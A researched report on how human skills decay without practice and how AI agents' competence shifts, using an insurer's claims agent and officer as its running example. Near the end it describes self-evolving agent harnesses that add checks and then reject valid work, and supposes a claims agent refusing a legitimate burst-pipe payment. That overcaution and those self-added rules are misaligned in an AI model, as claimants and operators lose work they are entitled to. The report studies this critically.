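The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus was the only subject of his own experiment. He read rows of 13 nonsense syllables aloud until he could recite them in order, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and learned the same rows again. He measured how much work the earlier learning had saved him. If the first learning took L minutes or readings, and relearning after a delay of t took Lₜ, then *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the savings as

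Q(t) = (L − Lₜ)/L

Someone who needed 25 readings the first time and 20 the second has saved 5/25, or 20%. Savings of 100% mean the person has forgotten nothing, and savings of zero mean relearning took as long as the original learning.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment in Amsterdam. Dros, then 22, was the only subject and spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists of 104 syllables.

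| Delay before relearning | Ebbinghaus's savings | Dros's savings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both men lost more in the first 20 minutes than in the rest of the month. Dros's last figure is unusually low compared with the 26% and 20% that the two subjects of an earlier German replication still saved after 31 days. Dros had learned the lists used for that figure at the start of the experiment, when he was learning faster, and adjusting for this raises his savings to about 14%.

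Ebbinghaus summarised his results in a formula, with t in minutes and logarithms to base 10:

Q(t) = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

He offered it only as shorthand for what he had found once, on himself. Extended far beyond his data, it gives savings of 19% after 90 days and 17% after a year. If the officer's skill faded like this, she would lose most of it in the first day, and her skill would be almost the same whether her permission lapsed after 90 days or after a year. The insurer would do better to give her a refresher within days of her training than to argue about the renewal date. If she instead lost skill at a constant rate, she would lose four times as much in a year as in 90 days, and the date would matter a great deal.

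### Knowledge that lasts for decades

Knowledge that people build up over years can last much longer. In *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people on Spanish they had learned at school up to 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used it since. Their knowledge declined for the first three to six years, then held steady for up to 30 years before a final decline. Individual pieces of knowledge seemed either to disappear within six years or to last more than 25. How much people retained depended on how much Spanish they had studied, their grades, and whether the test required recall or only recognition. According to *Visual memory*, Bahrick and colleagues also found that people could still pick out almost all their classmates from yearbook photographs 50 years after leaving school.

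An officer who settled claims for 20 years may therefore remember common policy clauses for a long time, and testing her in the tenth year might show little that a test in the seventh would not. A colleague who trained for only three months before the agent took over is probably still forgetting quickly. Bahrick's results also lend some support to the aviation rule that allows certain experienced pilots more time between night landings. But settling a claim takes more than knowing what the policy says, and skill may fade differently from knowledge.

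### Average losses across hundreds of studies

Researchers have combined studies of skill loss in meta-analyses, which put results from different tests on a common scale. The usual scale is d, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average after the gap − average at the end of training) / standard deviation

Suppose newly trained claims officers average 80 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If they average 66 after a year without practice, d is −1.4. The new average would be lower than about 92% of the original scores.

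Winfred Arthur and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis in 1998, using 189 data points from 53 articles. Their main result, as reported in Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023), was that skill loss grew from d = −0.01 within a day of training to −1.4 after a year or more without use. But only 2% of the data points came from gaps of more than a year, so the second figure is based on three or four results.

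The losses also did not grow steadily in between. In Tatel's breakdown of the 1998 results, the average was −1.01 after one to seven days, −0.65 after one to three months and −1.03 after six months to a year. This is probably because studies with short gaps used tasks that people forget quickly, such as memorising nonsense syllables, and not because people recovered their skill by waiting. When Tatel reanalysed studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, the loss of accuracy in the first week shrank to −0.13.

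Tatel's dissertation led to a much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), with 1,344 effects from 457 reports. It covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or steering a vehicle. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, while speed and scores that combined speed and accuracy fell by 0.06. The table combines these results with predictions from the dissertation. All rows except the last are in standard deviations.

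| | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from training | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.47 |
| Loss after 3 months | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Loss after 6 months | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Loss after 12 months | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Time until half the gain is gone | 6.5 months | 13 months | 11 months |

The last row is calculated from the others. Half the gain in accuracy is about 0.745. Tatel's line for accuracy starts with a loss of 0.25 and adds about 0.078 a month, so the loss reaches 0.745 after (0.745 − 0.25)/0.078, or a little over six months.

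These times assume that skill fades in a straight line, so they are not half-lives like those in Sato's trust scores. On a straight line, the whole gain in accuracy disappears soon after 15 months, whereas a half-life of 6.5 months would still leave a fifth of it. The data include too few long gaps to show which shape is right. Of the 493 gaps in the main analysis, 29 were longer than six months and 14 longer than a year. Curved lines fitted the accuracy data somewhat better, but they implied that unused skill sometimes improves with time, so Tatel kept the straight line.

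A larger problem for anyone setting a renewal date is that the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation between results for accuracy, 15% for mixed scores and 5% for speed. After allowing for time, the results for accuracy still varied with a standard deviation of 0.65. The predicted loss after six months is 0.72 standard deviations, but if the remaining variation follows a bell curve, 95% of results would fall between a loss of 2 standard deviations and a gain of about half of one.

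*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* gives even less support to a fixed timetable. This meta-analysis of training relevant to organisations combined 111 effects from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. The loss was 0.08 for gaps under a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 for longer ones, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. However, a regression with several factors did link longer gaps to greater loss. Tatel points out that none of the gaps exceeded 180 days, so the analysis can't rule out a steady decline over years. Because the analysis includes mental work, it is a closer match for claims handling than the larger review.

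### What speeds or slows the loss

How much skill people lose depends partly on the kind of task. Arthur's 1998 analysis found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. In the meta-analysis of organisational training, people lost most on tasks that required a moderate amount of thought and hardly any physical effort. Settling insurance claims fits that description.

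People also tend to forget a sequence of steps sooner than they forget how to steer. *The Doing*, Gawron's 2019 review for the American research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment with a simulated spacecraft. Subjects' control of the craft declined only moderately during the first three months without practice, but their handling of procedures was much worse after one month and fell sharply again at four. Arthur's analysis found the reverse, with larger losses on continuous tasks than on fixed sequences. Arthur and colleagues attributed this to most of their continuous tasks also being mental ones.

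Skill at complex tasks appears to last longer than skill at simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. It may also look more durable than it is. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* that a complex task needs a longer test, which gives people more time to relearn the skill while they are being scored.

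Practice beyond the point of mastery, which psychologists call overlearning, seems to delay the loss. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit (d = 0.63). Arthur's analysis found little effect, but 87% of its studies did not report enough to show how far people had practised past mastery. The benefit may wear off. In an experiment Gawron describes, 465 students practised a tracking task for one hour or eight, and the two groups performed equally well two years later. Bahrick's subjects kept their Spanish far longer, possibly because many of them had studied it for years rather than hours.

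Occasional use also slows the loss of accuracy. In Tatel's data, people who had some chance to perform the skill during the gap, for example on a simulator or in an earlier retest, lost about 0.06 standard deviations less accuracy a month than people who had none. This difference equals most of the average monthly loss. Tatel found no reliable benefit for speed.

The practice has to cover the whole job. Arthur and colleagues trained 81 students, in teams of three, on a simulated oil-rig rescue and brought them back after an average of 73 days. Each student performed the mission alone, taking all three roles, and with the team, taking one. Teams lost less skill if their members had first done a mission alone, but doing a team mission first did little for people's performance on their own. Similarly, an officer who only checks the repair estimates on house fires might not keep the ability to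 settle a whole claim.

### Relearning during the test

Early researchers noticed that people regain a lost skill much faster than they first learned it. Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days in the early 1900s, stopped for just over two years, and retrained for 11 days. His first attempts were worse than his old standard, but he got back to it with less practice than he had originally needed. One of the reviews Gawron summarises found that people typically returned to their former level in fewer than half the original number of practice trials.

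The same is true of working pilots. Gawron describes research in which commercial pilots' performance on check flights declined until about five and a half years after they had qualified. They needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency. Private pilots needed about 50 minutes of ground instruction and two and a half hours in the air.

Fast relearning helps an insurer, but it makes tests hard to interpret. Suppose the officer returns after two years and settles 20 test claims in four batches of five. She gets three right in the first batch, four in the second and all five in each of the others, so she scores 85%. That score reflects the skill she regained during the test as well as the skill she had lost. Her 60% on the first batch is the best evidence of how she would have done if the agent had failed that morning.

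In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons in Tatel's dissertation, people did better at the retest than at the end of training, and 122 of those retests came more than a week later. Some people may have relearned the skill during the test or practised during the gap without the researchers' knowledge. Others may have traded speed for accuracy, or the reverse, so that one score rose while the other fell. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) tested 150 people on four tasks after a month's break and showed that different ways of measuring the same performance bias estimates of decay, especially when people relearn. The true losses may therefore be larger than the averages suggest.

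Savings measure how quickly someone relearns a skill, while first attempts show how well she performs before relearning it. Murre and Dros describe an extreme case in which a person learns any row of syllables in one reading and forgets it within ten minutes. That person would score zero on an ordinary memory test the next day, but would show savings of 100% because relearning takes no longer than one reading. An insurer that can give its officer a week's notice before she takes over should look at how quickly she relearns. If she may have to take over without warning, it should look at her first few claims, before she has had any feedback.

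### Pilots and the skills that autopilots replace

Airline pilots fly constantly but rarely by hand, so they show what happens when people stop using one part of a skill but keep using the rest. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different cockpit aids. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. All had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. Only two still practised flying without both at least sometimes.

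The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. On the way to the airport without either aid, they strayed too far from the assigned altitude in 10% of cases and from the assigned speed in 15%, compared with 2% and 8% on autopilot. With only 16 pilots, differences this small could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. When Casner and colleagues made every airspeed reading wrong, all the pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised recognising faults in their regular training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse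 only a few familiar failures. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that regularly navigated by hand, so some of the errors may have come from poor learning rather than forgetting. They describe an older experiment with a stronger design, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The trainees' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly, much the same pattern as in the airline pilots.

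A recency rule based on total flying hours would have rated all 16 airline pilots as fully current, including the 15 who made significant errors without the navigation computer.

### Resuscitation and heart surgery

Rescuers have no time to relearn resuscitation during an emergency. Tatel notes that the quality of the first chest compressions and breaths may determine whether a patient survives. He cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after their first certification.

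That figure is alarming, but a pass rate depends on the pass mark as well as on how much people have forgotten. Suppose trainees finish a course averaging one standard deviation above the pass mark, so that 84% pass. Tatel's line for accuracy predicts a loss of about 2.1 standard deviations after two years, which would cut the pass rate to 13%. An average loss can therefore make most of a group fail. If the insurer sets its officers' pass mark close to their normal performance, it should expect many to fail after even a short break, and should decide beforehand whether an officer just below the mark is dangerous or only out of practice.

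Much shorter breaks seem to affect heart surgeons. *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* (Hockenberry and Helmchen, 2014) covers 56,315 bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. Each additional day a surgeon had spent away from the operating room raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points. Helmchen told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that about 2,700 of every 100,000 bypass patients die in hospital, and that each extra day away adds about 70 deaths.

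Surgeons might return from a break to a backlog of sicker patients, which would make the break look more harmful than it was. Emergency cases are a better test because neither the surgeon nor the patient chooses the day. Among 9,853 emergency patients of high-volume surgeons, *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation* reports an increase of 0.398 percentage points for each day away, about six times the overall figure.

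These surgeons were probably not forgetting how to operate. The average loss of accuracy in Tatel's studies was 0.08 standard deviations a month, or less than 0.003 a day. Hockenberry and Helmchen suggest instead that surgeons who have just returned may be less likely to recognise and treat life-threatening complications, which would also explain why their patients' hospital bills were slightly lower. If so, a 90-day rule would not help, because most of the risk falls on the first patients after an ordinary break. A hospital could ask a colleague to monitor those patients. It would also be a mistake to multiply the daily figure to judge a long absence. Thirty days at 0.067 percentage points a day would add two points and nearly double the death rate, and an estimate of the effect of one more day is poor evidence for so large an increase.

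### What a single renewal interval gets wrong

Suppose the insurer accepts a loss of half a standard deviation before an officer must renew her permission. On Tatel's lines, accuracy falls that far after about three months and speed after nearly six. Mixed scores start with a loss of 0.58, so they are past the limit by the first retest. A six-month rule would be about right for speed, three months late for accuracy and of little use for mixed scores. If the insurer set the interval to suit the skill that fades fastest, officers would spend time renewing skills they still had.

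It makes more sense to split the officer's job into parts. None of these studies tested claims officers, so the table relies on analogy.

| Part of the job | Closest evidence | What the insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what common clauses mean | Spanish learned at school | Test rarely, but retrain when the wording changes |
| Following the steps for a house fire | Procedures in flight and spacecraft simulators | Have her work through a past case every month or two |
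| Spotting a suspicious repair bill | Pilots' handling of faulty instruments | Give her unfamiliar examples, without warning |
| Operating the claims software | Pilots' hand-eye skills | Rely on occasional use |

The interval should also depend on the person. A newly trained officer needs an earlier first check than one with 20 years' experience. Early checks also help people retain the skill. Gawron describes an army experiment in which trainees who returned after four weeks and again two weeks later got more right at the end than trainees who stayed away for the full six weeks.

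An insurer with enough officers could measure how fast its own officers lose skill. It could divide officers who have stopped settling a type of claim into three groups, and test one group after a month, another after three months and the last after six. Each officer should take only one test, because the first would serve as practice for the next. The insurer should score the first few claims in each test separately from the rest, and record how long each officer takes to return to her old standard.

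## Whether working with AI erodes the skill needed to take over

Demoting the agent sends work back to the claims officer, so it reduces errors only if she is still good enough at those claims. She may have forgotten some of what she knew, and working beside the agent may also have changed her habits. For example, she may no longer look for problems the agent usually finds.

Bainbridge (1983) described this takeover problem for people who monitor automated industrial plants in "Ironies of Automation". An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new level smoothly, with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may handle the plant like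 a beginner.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that people may also have to take over at short notice, before they know what the system has been doing. Something has probably gone wrong already, so they may need more skill than the job normally requires. The claims officer might get her old work back on the morning the insurer discovers that many claims contain AI-generated photographs, and those claims would be harder than any she settled before the insurer adopted the agent.

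### Polish doctors on days without AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctors used it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives the results for examinations without AI in the three months before and after the software was introduced.

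| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The other differences could be due to chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas as often as before, but these were too rare for the study to reveal a small change.

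A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. The study had no group of doctors who went without AI throughout, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations for the drop.

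The share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the detection rate should have risen slightly rather than fallen. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the centres assigned all the later patients at random. If staff sometimes moved higher-risk patients to days with AI, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

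If AI did cause the fall, forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors kept performing colonoscopies and only three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it (quoted in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). An experiment cited by Zhou suggests a more specific possibility. Doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking growths, and a doctor who kept that habit without AI could miss growths.

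### Two studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and they compared 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from the others. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived got better even in the rooms without it, while the rest stayed about the same.

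An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI software and that the study covered no beginners. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a direct test. It followed 13 doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

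| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval runs from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Also, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

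The two results may be compatible. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, an insurer should worry most about the officer's first days after a demotion, and an average over several months could hide a bad first week.

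The officer could also have lost more skill than the doctors did, because she has handed over the whole task on small claims. AI pointed things out to the doctors, but they still moved the camera, searched the bowel and removed the growths.

### Failing to learn a skill

An Anthropic trial that often comes up in the same discussions measured how well people learn a new skill, rather than whether they lose one they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library worked. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Lenharo. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

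None of the engineers could have lost their skill with the library, because they had none to begin with. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the distinction in terms of what a person can do without AI before and after a period of using it:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Here K₀ is the person's unaided ability at the start, K₁ is that ability at the end, and ΔK is the change. The engineers' K₀ for the new library was close to zero, so the quiz compared how much the two groups had gained. The claims officer started with a high K₀, and the insurer needs to know whether her ΔK is negative.

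The trial is more relevant to a junior officer whom the insurer hires after the agent arrives. She may approve thousands of payments without learning to estimate the cost of repairing a flooded kitchen, and refresher training can't restore a skill she never had. The experienced officer also has to learn new repair methods and policy wordings, and she could fail to learn them even if she keeps her older knowledge.

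Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Engineers who let the AI write the code, or relied on it to fix their errors, averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked for explanations, or studied the code after the AI had written it, averaged between 65% and 86%. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have chosen the patterns with higher scores.

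Trials that assigned people to different kinds of help give firmer evidence. Fan describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which a standard chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam. In another trial, people with access to an assistant did better on a later unaided test. An insurer could similarly have its junior officers write down their own figure for a claim before they see the agent's.

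### Accountants who lost their software

The closest match to the claims officer is a group of accountants at a company in Finland, described in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). For seven years, the accountants relied on software, not based on modern AI, that calculated how much clients' buildings, vehicles and machines had fallen in value and filled in the tax forms. The software worked well, but managers withdrew it in 2015 because they wanted all the accounting on one new system, which did not automate this task. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do much of the work.

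The accountants also failed to allocate certain depreciation differences, because the old software had done it automatically and they did not know that anyone had to. They discovered the omission only when figures in the balance sheet failed to match, a year or more after the switch, according to *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). Managers had asked before the switch what the new system should do, but the accountants could not list features they had never noticed.

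The company had taken some precautions. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One accountant, the "key user", attended outside courses and taught the others, but a colleague admitted to tuning out because the software already applied the rules. The key user disliked the decision to withdraw the software and left soon afterwards, so the company lost much of its remaining expertise.

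The others recovered by copying the old software's reports into spreadsheets and working backwards to its rules. They wrote manuals, took courses and paid the software's maker for advice. Their manager came to see some value in having to understand the work again.

This evidence comes from interviews at one company, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. Only three interviewees had used both systems, and one of them had never done the task by hand, so the case combines lost skill with skill that never formed.

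Still, the case shows how a decline can stay hidden while the automation works. The accountants' reports were correct for seven years, so a manager who looked only at the results would have had no reason to doubt the staff. The accountants also knew in advance that they would lose the software, whereas a claims officer might have to take over the same day. Before that happens, the insurer should list every step the agent performs, including those that leave no trace in a settlement, such as checking whether a second insurer shares the cost.

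### Demoting the agent with and without practice

Suppose the agent's error rate on water-damage claims rises from 1% to 5%, and the insurer demotes it so that the officer must approve each payment. She will catch some of the errors, but she may also change some payments that were right. If the agent's error rate is p, she catches a share r of its errors and she wrongly changes a share f of its correct payments, then the error rate after her review is

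p(1 − r) + f(1 − p)

The demotion helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, that is, if rp > f(1 − p). The table uses assumed figures to compare an officer who regularly settles claims without the agent with one who doesn't.

| Per 100 water-damage claims | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's errors she catches | 80% | 40% |
| Share of correct payments she wrongly changes | 0.5% | 3% |
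| Errors if the agent keeps paying alone | 5 | 5 |
| Errors if she approves each payment | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| Errors if she settles every claim herself | 2 | 8 |

Demoting the agent removes most of the errors when the officer is practised. It creates slightly more errors than it prevents when the officer is unpractised, and claimants also wait longer. Demotion would start to help at an error rate of about 0.6% with the practised officer, but only at about 7% with the unpractised one. A 2% threshold for demotion would therefore be sensible in an office with practised officers but harmful in one with unpractised officers, even if both used the same agent.

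Practice is fairly cheap by comparison. If the officer settles 20 claims without the agent every 90 days, at half an hour each and $60 an hour, this costs about $2,400 a year. If a demotion lasts four weeks, with 100 water-damage claims a week, a practised officer would let through about 17 fewer errors than an unpractised one, which saves about $4,400 at $250 an error. Practice would pay for itself if the insurer had to demote the agent once every 22 months. The insurer can also use the same 20 claims to help test the agent, by comparing its settlements with hers.

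This calculation assumes that 20 claims are enough, which no study has tested for claims officers. The colonoscopy studies give mixed support for unaided practice. In Japan, detection held up at a centre where half the rooms had no AI. In Poland, doctors also worked without AI on some days, but their detection rate on those days fell. If they had become less attentive rather than less able, more practice of the same kind might not help. The officer's practice should therefore include feedback from a second expert on what she missed.

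If the agent fails and the insurer finds its officer out of practice, the insurer can hold the claims in a queue while it brings in another officer, or restore an earlier version of the agent if an update caused the failure. Both cause delay, but they avoid handing the work to someone who may do it worse.

### Testing the officer without the agent

The insurer can fill in the officer's half of that table only by testing her alone. Her results with the agent reflect both its ability and hers, and with a good agent they would look excellent even if she contributed nothing.

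In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. Those who asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute in the third phase, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so AI may not have caused the whole gap. But the AI users did better in the second phase than they could alone in the third, and an insurer would likewise overestimate its officer's unaided skill if it judged her by her work with the agent.

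*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides similar evidence on a larger scale, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site that does not enforce any limit on AI. Signs of heavy reliance on AI were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major contests. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if one has used it to learn and the other to avoid learning. Contests that prohibit AI select the people who have learned, which is one likely reason for the difference.

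The insurer should test the officer without showing her the agent's draft, and should include the kinds of claim that would lead to a demotion, such as those with suspicious photographs. Routine claims would test only whether she could take over on an ordinary day. The insurer should test at least two people, since the accountants' company lost much of its expertise when one person resigned. If everyone fails, the insurer should treat the agent as having no human fallback until somebody passes, and should not expand its permissions on the assumption that a person can step in.

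### What hospitals and airlines do

Hospitals have begun adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees may use it. European endoscopists have also published a curriculum on using AI safely.

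Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that other hospital groups now plan how to turn an AI tool off before they launch it. An off switch stops the tool from doing further harm, but the hospital also needs staff who can do the work afterwards. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

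The American 90-day rule for take-offs and landings is a longer-standing safeguard for airlines. But counting landings does little to maintain the planning and fault-finding skills that pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues struggled with most.

Some skills may not be worth preserving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it, he says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). Similarly, an insurer might keep a second AI agent in reserve and let its officers forget how to price windscreens. This works only if the two agents are unlikely to fail together. If both use the same model, deceptive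 photographs that get past one will probably get past the other, and the insurer will still need a person who can judge the damage.

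## Whether AI systems lose competence

A model's weights do not degrade with disuse, so an insurer can't use research on human forgetting to estimate how long its claims agent will stay competent. But the agent's competence also depends on its harness, any notes it has stored, the vendor's servers and the claims it receives, and each of these can change while the product keeps its name.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

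In March and April 2026, many users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The model's weights stayed the same, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling them they could change the setting back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

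The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted the software to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Instead, the software kept deleting it on every later turn. The model worked with less and less record of its reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

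On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words, and its final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic then ran broader tests, removing lines of the instructions to see what each did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

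Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither internal use nor tests initially reproduced the problems, partly because many staff were using different versions from the public. An outside developer, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude Code had become more inclined to edit code without studying it first. InfoQ says her findings fit the three causes, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings.

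The changes affected Anthropic's kit for building agents but not the direct connection to its models. An insurer that had built its claims agent with the kit could have had a worse agent while running the same model it had tested. The March bug was the closest thing in this episode to software losing competence through disuse, because a session had to sit idle to trigger it. A claims agent that waited two hours for a repair estimate would have been exposed to it. Many programmers watch Claude Code at each step, but nobody watches a claims agent that way, so the insurer might have noticed the decline later than the programmers did.

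### Learning one task and losing another

Some agents have a model study records of past work and rewrite the agent's harness, meaning its instructions and software. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, tested what happens when such an agent moves to a new kind of task. They kept the model fixed and improved the harness with two methods, which raised the agent's success rate on 50 bug-fixing tasks from 82% to 94% and 96%.

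The harnesses then learned from tasks that involved adding features to software. After five rounds, the first method's success rate on the original bug fixes had fallen from 94% to 32%, while the second method had lost 29% of its score. When the harnesses instead learned to write software tests, the agents lost almost all ability to fix bugs.

The worst result came from a check the harness had acquired for writing tests. It rejected any submission that changed files other than tests, because an agent writing tests should not change the program, but fixing a bug requires changing the program. When Zhao and colleagues added this one check to the best bug-fixing harness, its success rate fell from 96% to zero. Adding a new workflow instead cut it to 66%, and adding new rules about time limits left it at 96% but made the agent 79% slower. The samples were small and covered one model, but the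 fall to zero is far too large to attribute to chance.

A claims agent could go wrong in the same way. If its harness adapted to injury claims by requiring a medical report for every settlement, the agent might refuse to pay for a burst pipe. The model itself would still be capable of settling the claim. The insurer could recover the lost competence by restoring the old harness, whereas it can't restore an earlier version of a claims officer who has forgotten how to price a kitchen.

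AI agents can also lose competence gradually through additions that each seem sensible. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their workflow after failures on hard customer-service tasks. The revisions kept adding checks until the agents began to reject valid actions that were slightly unusual. Agents whose revisions had to preserve the original workflow's main features finished with a score of 52.8% on simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for agents without that requirement.

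### Notes that get worse with rewriting

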